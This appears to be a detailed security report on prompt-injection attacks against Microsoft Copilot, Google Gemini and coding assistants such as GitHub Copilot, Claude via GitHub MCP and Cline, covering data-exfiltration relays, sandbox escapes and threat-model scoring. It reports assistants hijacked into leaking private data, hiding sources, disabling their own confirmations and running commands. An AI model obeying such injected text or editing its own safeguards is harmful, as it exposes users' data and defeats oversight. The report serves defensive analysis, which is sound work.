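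The user's question had to lead Copilot to retrieve the email. Many RAG systems represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, with passages on similar subjects close together. They then select the passages nearest to the question. An email on a single subject has only one point, and few questions are close to it. Ravia didn't know whether Copilot worked this way, but his team planned as if it did. They wrote one long email with sections on several everyday personnel matters, so that a question on any of them might retrieve it. Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate. This step required no privilege other than the ability to send someone email.

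Microsoft's first control was a classifier, a program trained to recognise indirect prompt injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), and stop them before they reach the main model. The email passed because it looked like instructions to an employee, which are common in office mail. Ravia attributes the weakness partly to a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can use any subject, tone or language.

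The attackers then needed a way to get the data out, so they had the model write a link to their own server and add the most sensitive item in its context to the end of the address. Copilot was supposed to remove external links from its answers, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing them in Markdown, the simple formatting notation that chatbots use. At this stage the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

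Using an image removed the need for a click, because browsers load images automatically and the filter also missed the less common forms for images. This step used the browser's privilege to contact other servers while it displays a page.

The last control was a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which a browser may load images and other material for a page. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own services, and Ravia's team searched these for one that would fetch a second address. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found a preview service in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's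 server with the stolen data in the address.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email as a source. An employee would have seen at most a broken image in an otherwise normal answer.

Reddy and Gujral classify the final step as server-side request forgery, a long-known web flaw in which an outsider gets a server to make a request on their behalf, so Teams was a confused deputy as well. A reviewer who knew nothing about language models could have found this weakness by checking whether each address on the list would fetch another address supplied by a caller. The list Ravia published also included bing.com, which two later attacks used as a relay.

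EchoLeak could expose anything in the model's context, including earlier parts of the conversation and the search results. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, administrators had no setting that could have prevented it.

### The "LLM scope violation"

In his report, Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside Copilot. A scope violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He thinks the main warning sign in EchoLeak was that an email from outside the company referred to information beyond the email itself.

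Ravia compares the stranger's email to a program with few privileges, and Copilot's model to a "suid binary" that the program starts to reach things it can't reach alone. On Unix systems, suid is a marking on a program file that makes the program run with its owner's privileges, whoever starts it. The command for changing a password typically needs this, because ordinary users can't write to the file where the system stores passwords. A mistake in such a program can let any user act with the owner's privileges.

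The comparison describes the difference in privilege well, but a suid program is easier to secure than Copilot. Unix lets it check which user started it, so it can refuse requests that user has no right to make. It also usually accepts only a few commands in a fixed form. Copilot's model has neither advantage, because it reads the email, the salary file and the employee's question as one stream of text.

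Ravia wanted a narrower term than indirect prompt injection because he thinks narrower terms lead to better defences. His example is the stack overflow, one kind of buffer overflow. Naming it helped engineers develop the stack canary, a known value in memory that an overflow would change, which lets the program detect the damage and stop. A similar defence for Copilot would have to detect that text from an outsider had caused the model to use text from an insider, which is much harder than checking whether a value in memory has changed. According to Ravia's report, Aim has developed a product that detects this.

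Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, calling it "an extended variant" of attacks already known from a dozen products. The basic route was familiar, but earlier demonstrations, according to Ravia, had needed the user to point a chatbot at a hostile page or could leak only tightly limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, and it worked in a product that already had several of the recommended defences.

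Reddy and Gujral propose keeping external and internal text apart in the model's input. They suggest, among other things, putting tags around an outsider's text and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. But this works only if the model follows that rule, and determined attackers have got past training meant to enforce such rules before. A firmer option is to keep external mail out of the context for some tasks. Microsoft reportedly added settings of this kind after EchoLeak. They create a real trust boundary, although Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about that supplier's contract.

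### Links that carry a prompt

Researchers at the security company Varonis instead attacked Copilot through links. A link to a Microsoft site could contain a prompt for Copilot, much as a link to a search engine can contain a query. Anyone could write such a link, but Copilot ran the prompt with the access of the person who clicked it.

In Reprompt, the first of three attacks of this kind, Varonis tried to make Copilot put the user's name into a web address and then fetch it. According to Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, in most cases Copilot would not fetch an address unless the prompt gave a valid reason, and it might also alter the address first. Varonis got past both safeguards. The first offers little protection because an attacker who writes the prompt can invent a reason.

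The damage from CoSnitch, a flaw Varonis published in August 2026, depends heavily on what a user has connected to the assistant. UNU's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* explains that it affected Copilot Personal, the free consumer product. Varonis did not report that it worked on the Microsoft 365 version.

The researchers found a way to attack Copilot by asking it why it could not run a prompt automatically. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, they rephrased the question until its answers revealed a hidden option in Copilot's web address that ran prompts automatically. An attacker could then send someone a link that would start the data theft with a single click.

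The attacker could reach more data if the victim had connected other accounts to Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that the basic attack reached only what the victim had shared with Copilot in conversation. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the same click could also expose passwords in old emails, stored files and every appointment. The flaw, CVE-2026-24301, has a single severity score of 8.8 out of 10, although the loss could range from a few chat messages to most of someone's private records.

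Users decide which accounts to connect after release, which complicates a threat model written beforehand. The team has to either assume that users will make every connection the product permits or revisit the model whenever the product adds a new one.

CoSnitch could also make an injection persist. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared, instructions from the page could enter Copilot's permanent memory. Varonis says they would remain there even after the user changed their password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled the device, which are common responses to a break-in. The attack relied on Copilot's permission to write to its own memory while processing untrusted content.

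### SearchLeak and its disputed score

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a one-click attack on the business version of Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data it could take. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it. The link also contained the search for Copilot to run. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how a timing flaw let the browser load an image while the answer was still appearing, and how Bing's image search relayed the image request to the attacker.

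Accounts of the flaw's severity differ widely. Microsoft labelled it critical under its own severity system, according to The Next Web. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave it 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News (2026). TechRadar, however, reported that Microsoft had rated it 10 out of 10.

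Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the difference between the two scores to whether the attack is judged to need an action by the user. The CVSS formula supports this. A simple attack over the network that requires no account and exposes confidential data without altering any data scores 6.5 if a user has to take part and 7.5 if not. SearchLeak's victim has to click a link, so 6.5 is the better-founded score.

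Other Copilot flaws have shown the same gap between label and score. Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht weer kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maakten* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft called two of them critical, although they scored only 5.3 and 6.5. Companies rarely call a flaw critical when it only discloses information. A security team that ranks its work by CVSS score alone would give such flaws low priority, even when they expose a whole mailbox.

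### ReLeak: three more ways out

Aim Security's researchers, who found EchoLeak, became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the group's three new zero-click attacks on Copilot.

All three attacks began as EchoLeak did. The attacker sent an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and collected confidential material using the employee's permissions. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that Copilot did not obey direct commands in an email but could be deceived by instructions that resembled legitimate requests. The attacks differed in how the confidential material left the company.

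In one attack (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot wrote the data into an image's URL. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but required a click. Microsoft's June fix evidently left at least one other route through Bing open.

Another attack (CVE-2026-124132) used documents that Copilot generated. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's servers process them in the background. If Copilot wrote confidential data into a web address in one of these files, the servers might fetch the address and so send the data out. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

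This channel is easy to miss in a threat model because saving a file to the company's own storage looks like an internal action. A log of Copilot's actions might show only that it had created a report. The data left because a separate system, with its own network access, later read the file. Copilot's CSP offered no protection because it restricts what a browser loads, and this request came from a server.

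The remaining attack (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox where the assistant runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers found ways around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Companies can give the interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but Antipov says there is no confirmation that the flaw affected those agents.

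The data security company Rubrik had reported an attack called ChatMate to Microsoft earlier in 2026. The sandbox in that attack likewise had no internet access, but the machine it ran on did, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. A team that relies on a sandbox should therefore try to send data out of it before treating it as closed.

| Attack | What carried the data out | What the victim had to do | Identifier | Fixed |
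| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | An image request, relayed by Teams | Use Copilot normally | CVE-2025-32711 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | An image request, relayed by Bing | Click a link | CVE-2026-42824 | June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | A program running in the sandbox | Use Copilot normally | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Servers that process stored files | Use Copilot normally | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
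| ReLeak, image | An image request, relayed by Bing | Use Copilot normally | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

None of these attacks used a tool meant for sending messages, so a reviewer who only checked Copilot's tools for one that sends data would have missed every channel in the table. To find them, the reviewer would have to trace each thing Copilot can produce, such as an answer, a file or a program, to the software that handles it next.

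Cato's researchers had AI agents do much of the searching. The agents wrote test prompts, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals could do the same, and if they practise on their own Copilot accounts, their failed attempts won't appear in a victim's logs. That weakens David C's hope that failed tool calls will give defenders an early warning.

### Whether Microsoft has made "too little progress"

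Infosecurity Magazine quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their criticism is reasonable, because more than a year after EchoLeak became public, a stranger's email could still steer Copilot without the user clicking anything, and an image URL could still send data out through a Microsoft service on the allowed list.

The return of the relay is the harder of these to excuse, because engineers have long known how to stop a web service from fetching addresses for strangers, whereas nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile text. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher's account of one of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in March 2026, reports that the allowed list varied between the programs that include Copilot and was often too permissive. The researcher concluded that the list was not a reliable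 security boundary.

Microsoft, however, has several layers of defence and keeps repairing them. Defender for Office 365 inspects incoming mail, classifiers look for injected instructions, and further controls limit what Copilot's answers can load. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a repair reaches every customer without anyone installing an update, which was not possible for Log4j's developers. Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maken* reported that Microsoft fixed three more data-theft flaws this way in May 2026. Cato's researchers say that each ability added to Copilot creates more ways for data to leave through the old weakness, so some of Microsoft's work has gone into securing its own additions.

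Microsoft received the ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so it took four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter and roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to close the other two channels. Infosecurity Magazine calls the company's reaction prompt, which seems fair for the first repair but generous for the others.

A separate finding about Word shows more clearly how well Microsoft's repairs deal with injection itself. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the report, so that report could corrupt the next one in the same way. Someone still had to ask Copilot for each new draft or edit, so the instructions could not spread by themselves.

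The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) gives Måløy's timeline. Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says the full attack worked again with modified instructions on GPT-5.6 the next day. It still worked when he published his findings on 28 July 2026, 144 days after he reported them. His experience supports David C's warning about filters that block known phrases, and suggests that a better model alone won't solve the problem.

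Måløy's attack also causes damage that closing outbound channels can't prevent, because a board can receive false figures without any data leaving. Simple labelling doesn't stop the attack either. The second report is an internal file by an ordinary employee, so a rule that distrusts external documents would let it through, even though the instructions inside it came from a stranger.

The evidence supports Cato's verdict on outbound channels, because known remedies exist and the same kind of relay worked three times. The verdict is too harsh on injection, because Microsoft's competitors haven't solved that problem either.

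Cato also has a commercial reason to be harsh. It sells security products for AI agents, and Ravia's EchoLeak report ended by recommending Aim's own guardrail. Varonis and Rubrik sell security products too. Microsoft assigned identifiers to the flaws these companies reported and fixed them, which supports their findings. Their commercial interest is more of a concern for broader claims, such as Ravia's statement that existing public guardrails don't stop scope violations. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, don't promote a security product in their paper, but they take most of their facts about EchoLeak from Aim.

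There is no public evidence that anyone used these attacks against real victims. Varonis presented SearchLeak as a demonstration, and Cato knew of no affected customers when it published ReLeak. A company would have struggled to notice a theft because the request to the attacker's server could come from Microsoft's machines and the employee saw little or nothing wrong. Microsoft runs those machines and can look for traces that its customers can't see. Its statement that it found no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak.

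## Google Gemini and calendar invitations: a published risk assessment

Most of the Copilot attacks leaked company data. Google's Gemini assistant can also switch on a boiler, open a motorised window and start a video call, so a stranger's text can affect someone's home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Gemini do all three. The paper is also a threat model of a widely used product, with a rating for each threat.

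### How strangers' text came near the window controls

Anyone who knows a person's email address can invite them to an event (Google, *Invite people to your Calendar event*). Google Calendar often adds the invitation to the schedule without waiting for a reply (Captain, 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*), which is convenient for flight confirmations and work meetings. Users can limit automatic entries to known senders or to invitations they have answered, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. Google also warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

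In November 2024, Google let Gemini in Gmail look up and create calendar events (Google, 2024). Gemini's phone app can also operate devices through Google Home and, on Android, open other apps. More people are getting this combination as Google replaces Google Assistant with Gemini. Google scheduled Assistant's retirement on Android for 4 September 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026). Someone who only wants voice-controlled lights may now have an assistant that can also read their calendar.

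### From an invitation to an open window

Gemini divides its work among agents, each with tools for one service. A central model, the orchestrator, interacts with the user, plans the work and starts the agents. Google had built two barriers between services. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private, so the orchestrator received only that agent's output.

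That output was enough for an attack. A Calendar agent has to return the titles of events, and an attacker can write a title.

| Step | Permission it used |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title | Anyone with the victim's address may propose an event |
| The user asks about upcoming events, and the Calendar agent fetches them | Access to the user's calendar |
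| The agent passes the hostile title to the orchestrator | The agent's permission to report its results |
| The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator starts the Google Home agent | The orchestrator's authority to start any agent |
| The Home agent opens the window | The user's control over connected devices |

To get around the barriers, the instructions delayed Gemini's action until the user sent an ordinary reply, in this case thanks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published this technique, called delayed tool invocation. When the reply arrived, Gemini had finished the calendar request and was handling a new message, but the hostile title was still in the conversation. The orchestrator started the Home agent itself, so the rule against agents starting one another did not apply.

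The video attack took the same route to the Utilities agent, which can open web addresses and apps on an Android phone. The agent opened a Zoom meeting, and Zoom streamed video of the victim using permissions the victim had already given it. A reviewer who listed only Gemini's own permissions could have missed the risk of camera access. In another demonstration, the agent opened a web address containing the titles of six meetings in the phone's browser, sending those titles to an outside server.

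### How the paper scored the threats

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They first listed a private user's assets, which included personal data, apps, connected devices, and the user's location and state of mind. The attackers they considered ranged from marketers to burglars and jealous spouses. They assumed that every attacker knew the victim's email address and needed no expertise in attacking AI models.

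The team then described 14 threats in five classes, according to what the injected text managed to change or start:

- the current conversation
- Gemini's long-term memory
- another tool of the agent that read the text
- a different agent
- a different app on the phone

For each threat, the assessment graded financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical, and used the worst of the four grades as the impact. A deleted meeting was rated minor because the user can reschedule it, while live video of the user was rated critical.

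Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Four covered the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and the other two covered how often an opportunity arises and how much the victim has to do. Most attacks needed a laptop, degree-level computing skills, an email address, less than a day's work and a victim who asks Gemini a routine question. These requirements average 2.5 on the paper's scales, just above the cut-off of 2.4 for "very likely". A matrix then combined likelihood and impact into one rating.

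| Threats | Original rating | Rating with the authors' proposed defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
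| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper's headline figure is 73% of threats rated high or above, but its own list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The team ran only 11 of the 14. They argued that phishing would work because spam did, and that a worm would work because email theft did. For disinformation, they relied on Rehberger's earlier demonstration. The 73% could come from counting only the threats they ran, eight of which rate high or above, or from counting the Zoom attack twice, once for its calendar version and once for its email version.

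### Whether "very likely" means likely

The people who found the attacks also chose the scales, the cut-offs and the scores, and one of them, Or Yair, works for the security company SafeBreach. They published the scores, so anyone can redo the calculations. Lowering every likelihood by one level leaves the same ten threats at high or above, and lowering it by two leaves five. The headline result is therefore fairly robust to errors in likelihood and depends more on the impact grades, some of which are debatable. For example, opening a window counts as a critical loss of privacy because someone might photograph the person inside.

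A bigger problem is that the six likelihood scores mostly measure how easy an attack is to attempt and don't measure how often it works. The paper gives no success rates, even though a language model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions. The scores also leave out how many people own a motorised window and how many attackers would try the attack. The team ran every experiment on their own accounts, which shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would happen.

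The paper does address calendar settings, noting that the stricter filter would not stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who is already a known sender. Its broader aim was to refute the belief that attacking a real AI product takes expensive hardware, inside knowledge and machine-learning expertise, and the demonstrations are good evidence against that belief. "Easy to attempt" would have been a better label than "very likely".

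### Google's fixes and the revised ratings

The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By June, Google had added classifiers to detect injected instructions, stricter handling of web addresses, and confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control. It said it had tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google's statement called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its product.

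The revised ratings in the paper don't measure Google's fixes. They assume five defences that the authors themselves proposed:

- Agents keep their contexts separate.
- Gemini needs confirmation before one request sets off a series of tools or agents.
- Fixed rules catch suspicious inputs and outputs.
- Gemini needs confirmation for sensitive actions once outside data is involved.
- Gemini compares what it would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ.

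The assessment estimates that getting past all five defences would take a cluster of specialised processors, advanced AI expertise, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This reduces the average likelihood to 1.17, just under the cut-off of 1.2 for "unlikely". That estimate of attackers' effort is a guess, and one extra point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and return six threats to a high rating.

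### Two later tests

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, Yair reported new attacks on Gemini that he had found after Google's fixes. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how he delivered instructions through phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud. Anyone able to send the victim a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could deliver instructions this way.

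Gemini now refused every attempt at the old delayed technique. By trial and error, Yair worked out that Google was probably checking whether the user's latest reply made sense as permission, given what Gemini had just said. He then had Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not notice, next to a harmless question. The user said yes to the harmless question, and Gemini opened the window. The approval step failed because the attacker could influence how the question was worded and how it reached the user.

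Yair also got Zoom to stream video again. Google had begun checking whether web addresses were safe before Gemini opened them, but Gemini followed a redirect from an approved address to Zoom. Copilot's image requests had similarly passed through approved Microsoft services.

Beyond the calendar attacks, Yair saved a false name for the victim in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the victim's recent messages every evening. Because the memory belongs to the account, it carries over to the user's other devices (The Hacker News, 2026). Google confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone had used them against real victims.

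This did not directly test the paper's revised ratings, because Google's defences differed from the five in the paper and Yair knew Gemini far better than most attackers would. Still, he needed neither months nor a cluster of processors, so the estimate of an attacker's effort looks too high.

Researchers at Miggo Security found a simpler attack that used only the calendar. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), they put instructions in an invitation's description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised a day's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new event, which the attacker would have been able to see on many company calendars. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the instructions looked plausible by themselves and became dangerous only when combined with Gemini's permissions.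 According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), Miggo's Liad Eliyahu said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier invitation attacks. Google has since blocked it.

Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can't invite people to events or change an existing event's description. Neither limit would prevent this leak, because Gemini put the data in a new event, which the calendar's sharing settings made visible to others.

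Miggo's result also exposes a gap in the 2025 assessment, in which Nassi and colleagues scored only the outcomes they had thought of. They considered adding and deleting events only as a way to disrupt someone's day, so they scored the privacy impact as negligible and the overall risk as medium. The same permission can also be used to leak meeting details, which would rate very high on their own scales.

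### Promptware and its stages

Nassi and colleagues call this kind of attack promptware, meaning text, images or audio designed to make an AI application behave like malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a Lawfare article, divides it into seven stages. "Kill chain" began as a military term for the stages of an attack. The defence company Lockheed Martin later applied it to network break-ins, which defenders can try to interrupt at any stage. The Zoom attack went through five of the seven promptware stages.

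| Stage | Meaning | In the Zoom attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | The invitation's title |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | The title persuaded Gemini to take on a new role |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out what it can reach | Not used |
| Persistence | The instructions survive the current conversation | The invitation stayed in the calendar |
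| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions over the internet | Not used |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or people | Gemini opened Zoom |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Live video of the victim |

"Privilege escalation" has an unusual meaning here. It refers to making the model more likely to act, without giving it any new permissions. In the Zoom attack, the extra access came later, during lateral movement.

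Dividing an attack into stages makes a team consider what happens after hostile text gets in, whereas treating injection as a single event focuses it mainly on keeping the text out. For example, attacks differ in persistence. An invitation can affect Gemini only when a calendar request retrieves it, but the false memory in Yair's later test could affect every conversation, and deleting the invitation would not remove it. An attack can also skip stages. Miggo's attack used ordinary calendar actions and never left the calendar, so a defence against lateral movement would not have stopped it.

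In a longer research paper, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They count 22 with four or more stages (the abstract gives "at least 21"), none of them from 2023. They selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers were trying to show. It is weak evidence of how often criminals run such attacks.

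The paper's survey of defences is more useful to product designers. It lists many measures against the first two stages, only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. The paper also concludes that every measure that can strictly prevent an attack makes the product noticeably less useful. A confirmation button on the phone's screen, outside the model's control, could have stopped Gemini from opening the window, but people use voice control partly to avoid reaching for the phone.

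## Coding assistants: repository access, tokens and automatic approval

Programmers give their AI assistants more authority than most office workers or households do. A coding assistant edits files, runs commands and connects to the services that store and publish code. An attacker who steers the assistant may reach the developer's data and, in some cases, the computers of everyone who installs the developer's software.

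### Where the authority comes from

Most coding assistants run on the developer's computer under the developer's own account. A command the assistant runs can read whatever that account can read, which usually includes other projects, saved passwords and the keys for logging in to servers. Vendors often add limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code started with read-only access, asked before editing a file or running a command, and wrote only inside the folder where the developer had launched it.

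The assistant connects to remote services with an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The token has whatever permissions its creator gave it. Many developers store code on GitHub in repositories, each of which holds one project's files and their history. A GitHub token can cover every repository its owner can open or only selected ones. A broad token saves the developer from making a new one for each project.

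The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and carries out the model's calls to them. GitHub's MCP server can read code, manage issues (bug reports and requests) and open pull requests (proposed changes to the code). heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server uses the user's account, so it can also reach private repositories. GitHub told people setting it up to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting", which made a developer who mainly wanted the tool to work responsible for applying least privilege.

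### A public issue and a token for every repository

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes what a stranger could do with such a connection. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue in a public repository, and they filed one containing instructions for an AI agent.

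The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server had no bug. It carried out requests that the user had permitted the agent to make. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, pointed out that this one tool supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Claude Desktop prompted the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

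A narrower token would have changed the result without making the model any harder to fool:

| What the token allows | What the hostile issue could still achieve through GitHub |
| --- | --- |
| Read and write in every repository | Publication of private code and data |
| Read every repository, write nowhere | No pull request; a leak would need another outbound channel, such as an image in the chat window |
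| Read and write in the public repository only | Unwanted comments, pull requests or code changes in that repository |

With the last token, GitHub would have refused the request for private files regardless of the model's output. But that protection covers only the token. If the agent can also run commands, it may find the developer's saved GitHub login on the same computer, which gives access to everything. Private data can also come from local files or another MCP server.

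Narrow tokens are inconvenient for developers who work across several repositories. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that a developer can keep a broad token and start a new session to change projects. The company offers software that enforces this rule and would have blocked the demonstration. However, the software covers only calls that pass through it, whereas GitHub enforces a token's limits on every request made with that token.

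GitHub has since added its own controls. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode for the MCP server, which hides content in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. This removes most of the untrusted content. GitHub gives automated issue sorting as an example of a job that an attacker could try to hijack without lockdown mode. But a project that sorts public issues usually wants to hear from strangers, and lockdown mode would hide what they write. Another control, on by default for public repositories, blocks secrets such as keys and access tokens, but not private information such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

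### Permissions that the assistant could edit

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a different weakness in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that the assistant could create and change files in the open project without asking, and that the editor saved those changes to disk immediately. VS Code also read some of its settings from a file in the project folder, including an experimental setting, present in ordinary copies of the editor, that turned off all of Copilot's confirmations.

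An attacker could plant an instruction in a source file, web page or issue that made Copilot write the setting to turn off its own confirmations. Copilot could then run any command with the developer's privileges. The researcher first had it open the calculator, a traditional harmless proof, then showed that it could connect the machine to a server that sends further commands. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. The Melissa virus also turned off Word's macro warning, but only after a user had let it run, while the Copilot attack needed no approval from the developer.

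Letting an assistant edit project files freely saves many interruptions, and developers can review the edits later. Keeping settings in a file in the project folder lets a whole team share the same configuration. Combining the two was a mistake because the assistant could freely edit the file that controlled its own permissions, and the new setting took effect before anyone could review it.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix on 12 August, under the identifier CVE-2025-53773. At least two other people had found it independently. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft programming tool, as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. A team that checked only whether it used VS Code could have missed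 that its copies of Visual Studio were affected.

Other files in the project folder had similar power. One listed tasks for the editor to run, and another could add MCP servers. Developers often use several assistants in the same folder, so one assistant could also loosen another's rules. Embrace The Red prefers that a person approve every file change, but that adds many prompts. A more targeted remedy is to keep permission settings where the assistant can't write, or to require approval only for changes to those files.

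Files that contain instructions for the model need the same care. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the software around the model in 12 agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This software builds the model's input from many sources, such as memory files, tool descriptions and even folder names. The researchers found 282 sources that could carry a stranger's text into a more trusted part of the input or keep it for later sessions. For example, an agent could copy text from a web page into a memory file that it loads for every project. The researchers demonstrated attacks on all 12 agents, and some vendors, including OpenAI, have released mitigations.

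### How a public issue led to Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's servers, in which Claude read each new public issue and wrote a first response. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it.

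The workflow's GitHub token was fairly narrow. It could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change code. A reviewer who checked only the token might have approved the design. The route to Cline's users went through a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, set out the chain:

| Step | Privilege it used |
| --- | --- |
| Someone opens an issue with instructions in its title | Any GitHub user may open an issue |
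| Claude reads the title and runs a command | The workflow's shell access |
| The command replaces files in the shared cache | Workflows on the main branch share one cache |
| The nightly release workflow loads the altered files | Its trust in cached files |
| The altered files copy the publishing tokens | The release workflow's access to those tokens |
| The attacker publishes a new version of Cline | The nightly tokens also worked for full releases |

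Khan, a security researcher, tested the first steps on a copy of the repository. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline also replaced its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought the replacement was complete. The next day Khan received an anonymous message claiming that stolen credentials still worked. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

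At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only added code was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

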